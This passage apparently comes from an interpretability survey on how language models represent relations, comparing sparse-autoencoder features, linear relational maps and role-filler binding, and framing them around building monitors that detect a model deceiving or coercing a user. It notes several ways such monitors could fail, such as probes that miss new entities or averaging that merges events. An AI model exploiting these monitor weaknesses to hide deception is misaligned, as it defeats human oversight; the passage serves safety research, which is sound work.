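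The objection is much weaker for a safety monitor, which doesn't need to distinguish linguists from chefs. If it distinguishes four parties (the model, the user, the developer and anyone else), there are 12 ways to choose an agent and a different patient, so deceiving, coercing and helping would take 36 features. A model could easily have room for these and might see enough examples to learn them. Experiments would have to show whether any model has them, and finding an SAE feature labelled "deception" would not be enough.

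### Combined features and unstable sets

A feature like "user as deceiver" combines two concepts, and SAEs learn combinations of concepts. Grindrod's random sample of features from Gemma 2 2B includes one for sports injuries and their consequences, and another for negative values associated with companies or medical interventions.

Peng and colleagues argue that such combinations should often break up as an SAE gets larger. They imagine someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would be useful, but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks also appear apart, it is more efficient to have a word for each. They prove a similar result for SAEs. If activations are sums of basic features, then under certain assumptions larger SAEs recover more of those features,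 starting with the most common. To test this, they trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

It isn't clear whether this helps with detecting relations. If "user as deceiver" is one of the model's basic features, a large enough SAE should find it. But if the basic features are "user" and "deceiver", a large SAE should separate them, and its readout becomes a bag of concepts again. Improving the SAE could then make it harder to tell who deceives whom.

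Some evidence also suggests that the set of features active on a word is unstable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences like "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active when features for "yellow" are added. The paper used 200 series of such phrases, adding up to five adjectives to each noun. The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features originally active on the noun, and the loss grew with each adjective.

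The losses are less dramatic than they sound, because Bolik and colleagues counted a feature as lost even if it had been only weakly active. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had also been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Still, interference between overlapping directions seemed too small to account for the losses. Another possible cause is that a specific feature takes over from a general one, but SAEs designed to reduce this problem showed much the same pattern.

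The features on "user" must depend on the rest of the sentence to include the user's role. But adding "yellow" to "shovel" doesn't change any roles. If adding adjectives also changes the features on agents, a feature that detects deception by "the assistant" could miss deception by "the friendly new assistant".

### Giving each relation its own feature

One response to these problems is to decide in advance which feature will stand for each relation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *AlignSAE*. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to answer questions about 1,000 invented people, covering six relations such as birth city and employer. An ordinary SAE spread each relation over hundreds to thousands of features.

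AlignSAE reserves one slot for each relation, alongside 10,000 ordinary features. The researchers first trained it like any other SAE. They then trained it further on labelled questions so that the correct slot would be active, the ordinary features would not duplicate the slots, and the slots would be enough to predict the answer.

At layer 6, the most active slot was the correct one for every test question, and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. At layer 0, it was correct for only 24%, compared with 17% by chance. The researchers could also change the model's answer by amplifying a different slot. When they amplified the university slot during a question about someone's date of birth, the model named the person's university. Such swaps succeeded 85% of the time in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives 94.8%. When a swap failed, the model still usually gave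 the right kind of answer, such as a university that was not the person's own.

AlignSAE is good evidence that GPT-2 contains information about each relation and that a single slot can capture it. It is not evidence that GPT-2 already had one feature per relation, because the training produced the one-to-one match, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers also tried questions in which order matters. "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" and "Who is the mentor of the classmate of Barbara?" involve the same person and the same two relations. They trained the model to name the intermediate person first and then give the answer. For the first question, the mentor slot was the most active at the first name and the classmate slot at the second. The slots were correct at both steps in every case. Because the features were active at different tokens, they were enough on their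 own to distinguish the two orders.

This depended on the model writing out the intermediate step, and on having a label for the relation at each step. A slot for "the model deceives the user" would likewise need labelled examples of a model deceiving a user. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are hard to obtain.

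## The view that a relation is a map from one representation to another

On the second view, a relation such as "capital of" is a map. Unlike a sum of features, a map has a direction, so the map that takes France to Paris does not take Paris to France. If "deceives" worked like this, its map would take the deceiver to the deceived, not the other way round.

### Things as vectors, relations as matrices

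The idea is older than today's language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each thing as a vector and each relation as a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another by multiplication. Their simplest case used the digits 0 to 9 and additions that wrap around, so that 9 + 3 = 2. If the digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, adding 3 is a rotation by 108 degrees. This rotation takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. The system learned an equivalent layout by itself from 70 of the 90 possible sums and got the rest right.

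They also trained it on 112 facts about two family trees, such as who is whose aunt. With only three numbers for each person, it could fill in 12 facts they had held back. It could even name both of Colin's aunts without having seen either fact.

Maps can also be chained. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001) gives the example of inferring that Giovanni is Alberto's uncle because he is the brother of Alberto's father. If each relation is a matrix, multiplying Alberto's vector by the "father" matrix and then by the "brother" matrix should give Giovanni's vector.

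### Looking for such maps in a language model

Paccanaro and Hinton built their system to represent relations as matrices. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues asked whether ordinary language models had learned something similar. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The subject representation *s* is the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a fairly early or middle layer, after the model has added information about him. The object representation *o* is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function *o* = *F*(*s*). The hypothesis is that, for a given relation, this function is close to

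*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

where *W* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. Hernandez and colleagues obtained both from the model itself, without training anything:

1. They chose eight examples of the relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments.
2. For each one, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly.
3. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get *W*.
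4. They averaged what was left over, *F*(*s*) − *Ws* with each example's own Jacobian as *W*, to get *b*.

If *F* had the form *Ws* + *b*, its Jacobian would be the same everywhere and the method would recover it exactly. In practice, the average Jacobian underestimated how much *o* changes, so *W* was also multiplied by 2.25.

This invented example shows the arithmetic without that last correction. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the model finds capitals with the function *F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*, *y*²).

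| Country | *s* | Capital | *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 1) | Paris | (2, 1) |
| Japan | (2, 3) | Tokyo | (5, 9) |
| Egypt | (3, 2) | Cairo | (5, 4) |

The Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2*y*), so its second row is (0, 2) for France and (0, 6) for Japan. Averaging the two Jacobians gives a *W* with rows (1, 1) and (0, 4). The leftovers are (0, −1) and (0, −9), so *b* is their average, (0, −5). For Egypt, which was not used to compute *W* or *b*, *Ws* + *b* is (5, 8) + (0, −5) = (5, 3). This is slightly off, but Cairo is still the nearest capital.

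Hernandez and colleagues used two measures. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same answer as the full model for new subjects. Causality is how often the map, run backwards, shows how to edit *s* so that the model gives a chosen different answer *o*′. The edit is

Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

Adding Δ*s* = (−2.25, −0.75) to Egypt's representation makes the toy model output "Paris". The change moves Egypt to (0.75, 1.25), close to France, and the model's own function maps that point to about (2, 1.6), which is closest to Paris.

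The tests covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, from past tenses to the colours of fruit. The researchers kept only facts that GPT-J got right. Faithfulness averaged 59% and exceeded 60% for 48% of the relations. Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. A selection shows how much the results varied between relations.

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
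|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport that a person plays | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Archenemy of a superhero | 90 | 30% | 60% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Father of a person | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, so it was using some other method. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a single linear step can't handle very large sets of names. The relations between people or characters (father, mother and archenemy) all scored 30% or less, which is discouraging for finding "deceives" this way. But these relations also have very many possible answers, so the low scores may be due to the number of names rather than the kind of relation.

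Some of the successes are also weaker than they look. An answer counted as correct if its first token was correct, which is a weak test for universities because many of their names begin with "University of". Other relations, such as the gender the model associates with an occupation, had only two possible answers. But the matrix matters, because adding a fixed vector without it matched the model much less often.

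A relation's map can sometimes recover a fact that the model's output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, so that it almost never gave the true answer. When they applied the relation's map to the activation at the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), the true answer ranked first for 54% of these prompts, and for 63% of prompts that told the model to repeat the falsehood. This is evidence about one part of deception, the speaker's disbelief in what it says, but GPT-J was copying its prompt and need not have intended anyone to believe the falsehood.

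### From a map to a concept direction

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverted map to find features. To find a direction for "located in France", they took the activations from examples where "France" was the answer, subtracted *b*, and multiplied by an approximate inverse of *W*. They then averaged the results and scaled the average to length 1. The activation for "Paris" should point more in this direction than in the one for "located in Germany".

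The inverse is approximate because many parts of *W* have almost no effect on the output, and inverting those parts turns small errors into large ones. For Llama 2 7B, Chanin and colleagues kept only 192 of the 4,096 dimensions. They also read the answer from an earlier layer than Hernandez and colleagues had, and averaged over all of the answer's tokens.

The paper compared these directions with a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear probe. It left out relations like "capital of" because each answer belongs to only one subject, which would leave no examples for testing.

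| Model | Measure | Inverted map | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Correct classifications | 81% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | Successful edits | 78% | 69% |
| GPT-J | Correct classifications | 81% | 75% |
| GPT-J | Successful edits | 84% | 76% |

The difference between the map and the probe in classification on GPT-J was not statistically significant, and the probe did significantly better on one of the five ways of splitting the data. But the map was consistently better for editing. This makes sense if a probe learns anything that correlates with the answer, whereas the map comes from the computation that produces the answer.

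When the map was trained on a single example, the direction for "located in France" was 69% accurate if the example was a city in another country and 31% accurate if it was a city in France. This difference remains unexplained.

For facts like these, the map view and the feature view are compatible. Combining a map with one of its outputs gives a feature, so "located in" and "France" give "located in France". In principle, "deceived by" and "the model" could likewise give "deceived by the model", if a map for "deceived by" exists.

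### What the maps contain

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested how well the matrix *W* works without *b*, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's original scheme. They used GPT-J and pairs of words from a standard set of analogies. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, *Ws* matched the model 90% of the time, compared with 95% for *Ws* + *b*. For the other relations, which involved meanings and facts, the figures were 40% and 61%.

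They also tested two relations in other languages with Llama 7B. For the typical colour of a thing, the full map scored 70%, the matrix alone 19%, and adding *b* to the subject without any matrix 45%. In such cases the map may work largely by pushing the model towards a kind of answer, here a colour, as the relation components found by Deng and colleagues seemed to do. Xia and Kalita did not test whether edits based on their maps would change the model's answers.

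A more serious problem for this view is that maps for different relations can be interchangeable. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each map to the subjects of every other relation in a set of 79, many of them related. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic worked about equally well on one another's subjects, scoring around 65%. The occupation map even scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, although both scored only about 30%. The same pattern of related groups appeared in three models.

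Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract a general property, such as "country" or "gender", rather than represent distinct relations. The fruit example is the most worrying for detecting deception, because the relation changes while the subjects and the kind of answer stay the same. Maps for "deceived by" and "helped by" could both return whichever other party is most prominent. Testing each map on sentences about the other relation would show whether this happens.

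Relations also differ in how far apart their terms are. Osaka is part of Japan, Japan is part of Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia is part of Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used Chanin and colleagues' method to fit a separate map for each step. They covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and tested the maps on branches they had not used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

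In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent 52% to 93% of the time, depending on the domain, compared with 36% to 72% for trained probes. Edits succeeded 35% to 67% of the time with the maps and 20% to 58% with the probes. Each step had its own map, so the answers could contradict one another. For example, the maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia.

Maps fitted on one domain often classified items in another, but edits based on them mostly failed there. So even "is a kind of" does not seem to have one map that the model uses in every domain. The maps did not work better in larger models either. In Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four tested, edits succeeded only 12% to 55% of the time.

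In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) started from whole sentences, whereas the studies discussed so far start from a word or name. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B what language each of thousands of sentences was in, what tense it was in, whether it was subjective and whether it was true. They then trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer, correct or not, from its activation on the sentence without the question.

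On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained probe scored about 0.9 or higher for tense and truth in both models. For language it scored 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. For subjectivity it scored 0.88 in Llama and 0.50 in Gemma, but the Gemma score means little because Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every question about subjectivity. The Jacobian method came close to the probe only for truth. It may therefore miss linear structure, or the probe may find information that the model does not use to answer. Valer and colleagues did not run interventions to distinguish these possibilities.

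### Stored facts and events in context

The evidence supports a limited version of this view. In models that are small by current standards, many relations are close to linear maps, and edits based on those maps often change the model's output. But nearly all of these relations are stable facts about words and entities, with one right answer. Some, such as the tense of a sentence or the colour of a fruit, aren't strictly relational concepts because they are properties of a single item.

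Events are different because their participants can change from one text to the next. Suppose one text reports that Anna threatened Ben, and a matrix for "threatened" maps Anna's vector to Ben's. If another text reports that Anna threatened Carla, the same matrix would have to map Anna's vector to Carla's. But a map gives only one output for each input, and the model's weights do not change between texts. Whatever distinguishes the two cases must therefore be in the activations, and the model has to build it from the context.

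Word order is also a constraint, because the activation at "Anna" in "Anna threatened Ben" cannot include information about Ben, whose name comes later. The activation at "Ben" could include the information that Anna threatened him, and a map for "threatened by" could then extract her name. But attention heads would already have done the binding, and the map would not explain how they did it.

A defender of the view could respond by starting the maps from the sentence instead of the person. The relations would then be roles, such as "the one who made the threat in" and "the one who received it in", each with its own map from the sentence's activation to a participant. The same two maps could apply to Anna and Ben, Anna and Carla, or a user and a model. Valer and colleagues' method would suit this because a researcher could ask "who made the threat?" and allow only "the user" and "the model"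 as answers. Role-swapped pairs would show whether the maps worked. None of Valer and colleagues' four questions depends on roles, though other researchers have used the Jacobian method to fit an agent-patient direction.

Paccanaro and Hinton themselves extended their method to events, though only in a tiny system. In the 2001 paper, Paccanaro and Hinton trained it on four-word sentences such as "pretty girl help scientist", with a vocabulary of 14 words. The system multiplies each word's vector by matrices for its position and adds the results. If *A* is the combined matrix for the first noun's position, *V* for the verb's and *P* for the second noun's, then leaving out the adjective gives

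*A* · girl + *V* · help + *P* · scientist

Swapping the nouns in *A* · girl + *V* · help + *P* · scientist gives *A* · scientist + *V* · help + *P* · girl. The two sums differ by (*A* − *P*)(girl − scientist), so we can tell them apart if the matrices *A* and *P* are suitably different. After training, the system could generate all the sentences that followed the rules implicit in its examples, and no others.

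Paccanaro and Hinton note that linear maps cannot represent some relations among three or more things, and that adding a nonlinear layer removes this limit. The limit could matter for coercion, which involves two parties, a demand, and a threatened consequence. In the extended version, "help" is a vector like "girl", and the matrices represent places in the sentence instead of relations. This makes the scheme close to the view that relations are roles bound to fillers.

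## The view that relations are roles bound to fillers

The third view is that a model represents an event by combining each participant with its role and adding up the combinations. The filler "user" is then the same whether the user deceives or is deceived, and the role "agent" is the same whoever fills it. The idea played a part in a debate that began in the 1980s about whether neural networks could explain human thought.

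### An old challenge to neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the neural networks of the time could not explain human thought. Their main evidence was what they called systematicity. For example, no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book could easily have such gaps, because they could learn one phrase without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the thoughts these two sentences express, like the sentences themselves, must consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

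They also considered the solution that the feature view would suggest, a set of features such as "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". They objected that "John as agent" and "John as patient" would have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels. Nothing would ensure that a network with one of these features also had the other, so it would be an accident that people can think both thoughts.

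Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, but they thought the explanation would then lie in the symbols. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had already proposed a way to implement such a system with vectors in 1987, called the tensor product representation, and he published a longer account in 1990. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that it was still unclear whether his scheme and several others met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. This matters less for interpretability, because the scheme makes predictions about activations either way.

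### How tensor products work

A tensor product multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another and arranges the results in a grid. For a filler *f* and a role *r*, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *f* ⊗ *r* is *f*ᵢ × *r*ⱼ. The representation of an event is the sum over its participants:

*E* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

Suppose the fillers are model = (1, 0) and user = (0, 1), and the roles are agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The table leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, and lists each grid row by row.

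| Sentence | Agent's grid | Patient's grid | Sum of the grids | Sum of the fillers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the user | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| The user deceives the model | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Adding the fillers gives the same result for both sentences, but adding the grids gives the identity matrix for one and its mirror image for the other.

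Reading a filler back out is called unbinding. It requires a vector *u* whose dot product with the chosen role is 1 and with every other role is 0. Because (*f* ⊗ *r*)*u* equals *f* multiplied by *r·u*, multiplying *E* by *u* leaves only the filler in the chosen role. In the example, the *u* for the agent role is (1, 0), which picks out the first column of the grid. That column is (1, 0) in the first sentence, which represents the model, and (0, 1) in the second, which represents the user.

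The roles don't have to be perpendicular. If patient were (1, 1) instead, the first sentence would give the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and *u* = (1, −1) would still recover the model. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

An activation is a list of numbers, not a grid, so researchers who look for this structure in a model allow for one more step:

*h* = *W* vec(*E*) + *b*

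Here vec(*E*) is the grid written out as a list, and *W* and *b* can stretch, rotate and shift it. For any one role, this is the same as multiplying the filler by a matrix. The formula for the first sentence can therefore also be written as *A* · model + *P* · user + *b*, where *A* is the matrix for agents and *P* is the matrix for patients. Paccanaro and Hinton's system represented its four-word sentences this way. For events, then, the map view and the binding view can be equivalent, provided the maps belong to roles and not to verbs like "deceives".

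### What a probe would find

If a model's activations have this form and *W* preserves the information in the grid, a linear probe can detect that the model is the agent. In the example, the probe only has to read the top left entry of the grid, which is 1 when the model deceives the user and 0 when the user deceives the model. The probe would therefore pass a test on role-swapped pairs, but passing would not be evidence for binding over ordinary features, because a feature for "model as agent" would produce the same result.

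The probe can fail on new entities. If "developer" is perpendicular to both "model" and "user", it adds a third row to the grid. A probe trained only on sentences about models and users has learned no weight for that row, so it would miss a developer who deceives someone. Real fillers are probably not perpendicular. If "assistant" has a similarity of 0.8 to "model", a probe for "model as agent" would give an assistant who deceives someone a score of 0.8. The score would depend on how similar the two fillers are, even though the role is the same.

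Unbinding avoids this problem, because the same *u* recovers the agent whoever it is. A monitor could extract the filler of the agent role and then check who it is. To see whether role probes transfer to new words in practice, we have to look at the experiments on who did what to whom.

### Two events at once

Generic roles like "agent" and "patient" become ambiguous when a text describes two events. Consider "Alice deceives Bob and Bob helps Alice" and "Alice helps Bob and Bob deceives Alice". Both give the sum

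Alice ⊗ agent + Bob ⊗ patient + Bob ⊗ agent + Alice ⊗ patient + deceives ⊗ verb + helps ⊗ verb

No detector could use this sum to identify which of them is the deceiver. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out the same problem for features, using the example "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally".

One remedy is to give each verb its own roles. The first sentence then includes Alice ⊗ deceiver and Bob ⊗ helper, and the second includes Bob ⊗ deceiver and Alice ⊗ helper. But this still fails when a sentence describes two events of the same kind. "Alice deceives Bob and Carol deceives Dan" has the same deceivers and the same victims as "Alice deceives Dan and Carol deceives Bob". Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that even features that specify a whole event, such as John's loving Mary, can't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

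The other remedy is to represent the two events at different tokens. The activation at the end of each clause could represent that clause's event. But a monitor that averages activations over a whole text before applying a probe adds the two events together again, which brings the ambiguity back.

### How binding could distort a search for features

Tensor products are only one way to bind fillers to roles. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey three families of mechanisms:

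- **Matrices.** The ordered pair (*x*, *y*) becomes *Ax* + *By*, with a different matrix for each place.
- **References between tokens.** One token carries a pointer to another token's position, or both carry a matching identifier, a mechanism that the next section examines.
- **Tensor products and their relatives.** The grid for two vectors of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million entries, so most of these schemes compress it to the size of the original vectors and accept some error when reading it back.

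Wattenberg and Viégas then ask what SAEs and probes would find in a network that used such mechanisms. They predict three kinds of distortion.

The first is what Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. If activations have the form *x* + *Ay*, a concept with direction *v* has a second direction *Av* when it occurs in the second place. An SAE would find both directions and present them as two features. In a deception case, it might find one feature for the user as agent and another for the user as patient. Someone naming them from the texts that activate them most could easily call both "user". Merging them as duplicates would then lose the information about who deceives whom. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest checking whether a single matrix maps many features onto their apparent duplicates, which would be good evidence of echoes.

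Second, the best direction for predicting a behaviour may not be the best one for changing it. For example, a layer might add to each token some information about the previous token, multiplied by a matrix *A*. If *v* represents toxicity in the current word, *Av* then represents toxicity in the previous one. A probe trained only at harmless words that follow toxic ones would learn *Av*. But if the model's next word depends more on *v*, subtracting *Av* would do little to reduce toxicity. This is one possible reason for the gap between decodability and use.

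The third distortion is "dark matter", meaning information that the usual methods miss. If a network binds pairs of concepts by tensor products, 1,000 concepts can give a million combinations, most of them rare. An SAE might find features for "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss their combination because its training data contains too few examples of inspiring architecture. It could likewise find features for the parts of "the model deceives the user" but miss the combination.

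These are conjectures about idealised networks. When Wattenberg and Viégas wrote, evidence for tensor-like binding in real networks was mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had mostly failed to find it, but there were signs of it in recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time.

### Fitting the structure to current models

Zhang and McCoy looked for tensor products in transformers. They generated all 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will help the chef" that can be made from 77 occupations and five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call). They recorded one activation per sentence in six models. For the three language models, this was the last-layer activation at the full stop, because the full stop comes after the whole sentence.

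The researchers fitted the formula *h* = *W* vec(*E*) + *b* to these activations. They specified each sentence's subject, verb and object, and learned the vectors for the words and roles, along with *W* and *b*, through training. They measured the fit on sentences not used for fitting, using *R*², the share of the variation in the activations that the formula reproduces.

| Model | Type | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
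| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for the language models because they weren't trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop.

The study's main purpose was to derive four familiar tools from this one fit, without training each separately. The simplest is the analogy. If we start with the activation for "the doctor will see the pilot", subtract the one for "the doctor will help the student", and add the one for "the lawyer will help the student", the result should be close to the activation for "the lawyer will see the pilot". This is because the two "help the student" sentences differ only by (lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject in the formula. Analogies using this difference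 from the fit were at least as accurate as those using the models' own activations.

Zhang and McCoy derived a probe by approximately reversing *W*, unbinding one role, and comparing the result with the vectors for the possible fillers. In EmbeddingGemma, the derived probe for the subject was right for every test sentence, and an ordinary trained probe was right for 99.8%. In ModernBERT, the derived probe was right for 90% and the trained probe for 99%. These probes had to distinguish the subject from the object, which would be impossible if the representation were only a bag of concepts.

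Linear probes can't always recover the information in such representations, though. Zhang and McCoy also trained small recurrent networks to reverse lists of six numbers. In one type of network, a trained probe identified the first number only 59% of the time, and the derived probe did about as badly. Yet the network still reversed more than 99.9% of lists correctly when the researchers replaced its internal state with the fitted version, so the fitted version contained the information that the probes missed.

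For SAEs, Zhang and McCoy constructed one feature for each of the 159 pairs of a word and a role, such as "linguist as subject". They scored a feature by how often it was more active on a sentence with its pair than on one without. The constructed features averaged between 95% and 100%, depending on the model, compared with 73% to 98% for ordinary SAEs. This score is a weak test of whether a feature represents a role. A feature that responded to "linguist" in either role would still score about 99% for "linguist as subject", because only one in 77 of the other sentences has a linguist as its object.

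Finally, the researchers used patching on three language models completing prompts like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". They replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a prompt about an actor, and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards its answer to the actor prompt. They then repeated this with activations calculated from the fit. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the original and calculated activations had a correlation above 0.999 in each model. This is strong evidence that the fit captures what changes when one noun replaces another. But the noun was the subject in both prompts, so the experiment did not test what happens when an entity changes roles.

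The experiments have limits that matter for detecting deception. Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles by hand. In the sentences they fitted, the subject was always both the second word and the agent, so we cannot tell from the results whether the models represent agents, grammatical subjects or just positions in a sentence.

The good fit also does not rule out the feature view. Each word's vector had at least 128 numbers and there were only 82 words, so the fit could have given every pair of word and role its own direction, with nothing in common between "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object".

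### Binding or a list of pairs

Leaving some pairs out of the fit can test whether a model combines fillers with roles. If it does, the vectors for "scientist" and "subject" should be enough to predict "scientist as subject". If each pair has an unrelated direction, the other sentences wouldn't help. Zhang and McCoy left out seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects when fitting the three embedding models. The fit reproduced 95% of the variation in sentences with the missing pairs, compared with 97% in other sentences.

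McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of this test on seven language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their sentences described two events, as in "the spy helped the poet, and the baker called the sailor". They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop, and then gave it the fitted activation instead. In some sentences, three of the nouns were in roles they never had in the data used for the fit. If role-filler pairs were unrelated to one another, the best strategy would be to place the other words correctly and guess the order of these three, which would succeed one time in six. The fits did much better than this in all seven models. Reconstruction also requires information about which clause each noun belongs to, so the activation must distinguish the two events.

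This is good evidence for binding in the structure of the activations, but it doesn't measure the models' abilities. McCoy and colleagues left the pairs out of the fit, but the language models' training text presumably included scientists in every kind of role. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks whose training text contained "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A model might likewise represent familiar combinations in an orderly way and still handle a new one badly.

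McCoy and colleagues also edited roles directly, in GPT-OSS. In one task, the model had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The researchers subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective. In 98% of such cases, the model responded as if the economists were polite instead of the tourists. Moving a whole relative clause worked 96% of the time. These edits are close to what a monitor would need because they move a description from one participant to another, but they do not reverse who did something to whom.

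The researchers had to edit many tokens to change a role reliably. When they edited only the word itself, replacing it with another word still worked almost as well, but moving it to a new role worked much less often. Information about roles therefore seems to be spread over later tokens, so a monitor that reads only the activation at "user" could miss the user's role.

For sentences with varied grammar, including passives, roles based on word position fitted the activations at full stops much better than roles based on syntax. Position alone would mislead a monitor reading "the user was deceived by the model", where the deceiver comes last. But when GPT-OSS was turning sentences into the passive or the present tense, edits based on sentence structure usually worked, while edits based only on word order usually failed. So the model was using more than word order in these tasks.

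### Attention as binding

These fits describe the structure of activations but don't explain how a transformer produces it. A successful fit also doesn't distinguish tensor products from the other major schemes in this family, which McCoy and colleagues note are all special cases of the formula.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes that attention heads bind roles to fillers. A head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each activation. It compares the query at the current token with the keys at that token and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. In Dhayalkar's interpretation, the keys act as roles, the values act as fillers, the query specifies which role to look up, and the residual stream adds up the results.

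This would be a soft form of unbinding. Suppose the key for "model" is (1, 0), standing for the agent, and the key for "user" is (0, 1), standing for the patient. With a query of (4, 0), the matches are 4 and 0, and the usual attention formula, without its scaling factor, gives about 98% of the weight to the model and 2% to the user. With a weaker query of (1, 0), the weights are about 73% and 27%, so the output blends the two. Dhayalkar suggests that such interference could explain why language models sometimes confuse variables or swap roles.

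The paper reports no experiments. For its account to work, a head that retrieves "model" must also mark it as the agent when adding it to the residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas describe how this could happen. Each head multiplies what it retrieves by its own output matrix, so a head that looks up agents would add *A* · model and one that looks up patients would add *P* · user. Together, these give the sum that the fits assume. However, the matrices of different heads may not be distinct enough to keep the roles apart.

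Word order complicates the proposal too. In "the user deceives the model", the key at "user" can at most mark the user as the first noun, because the verb comes later. To identify the deceiver, a head at a later token would have to attend to the first noun if the verb was active and to the noun after "by" if it was passive.

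## How language models keep track of which attribute belongs to whom

If models bind fillers to roles, researchers should be able to find the part of the activations that does this and change the model's answers by editing it. Most studies have looked at attributes, such as where someone lives, because these are simpler than events. A typical test gives a model the text "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome" and asks "Where does Bob live?"

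### Binding identifiers

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that models give both members of a pair matching tags, called binding IDs. The tags contain nothing about people or cities and only show which items go together. To answer the question about Bob, the model picks the city whose tag matches Bob's.

On their account, the tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

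"Alice" = Alice + *e*₁   "Paris" = Paris + *a*₁

"Bob" = Bob + *e*₂   "Rome" = Rome + *a*₂

The model tags people (*e*) and places (*a*) with different vectors, but it treats *e*₁ and *a*₁ as a match. Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. Their texts paired people with countries, and the model had to name the capital of a person's country. The same reasoning applies to cities.

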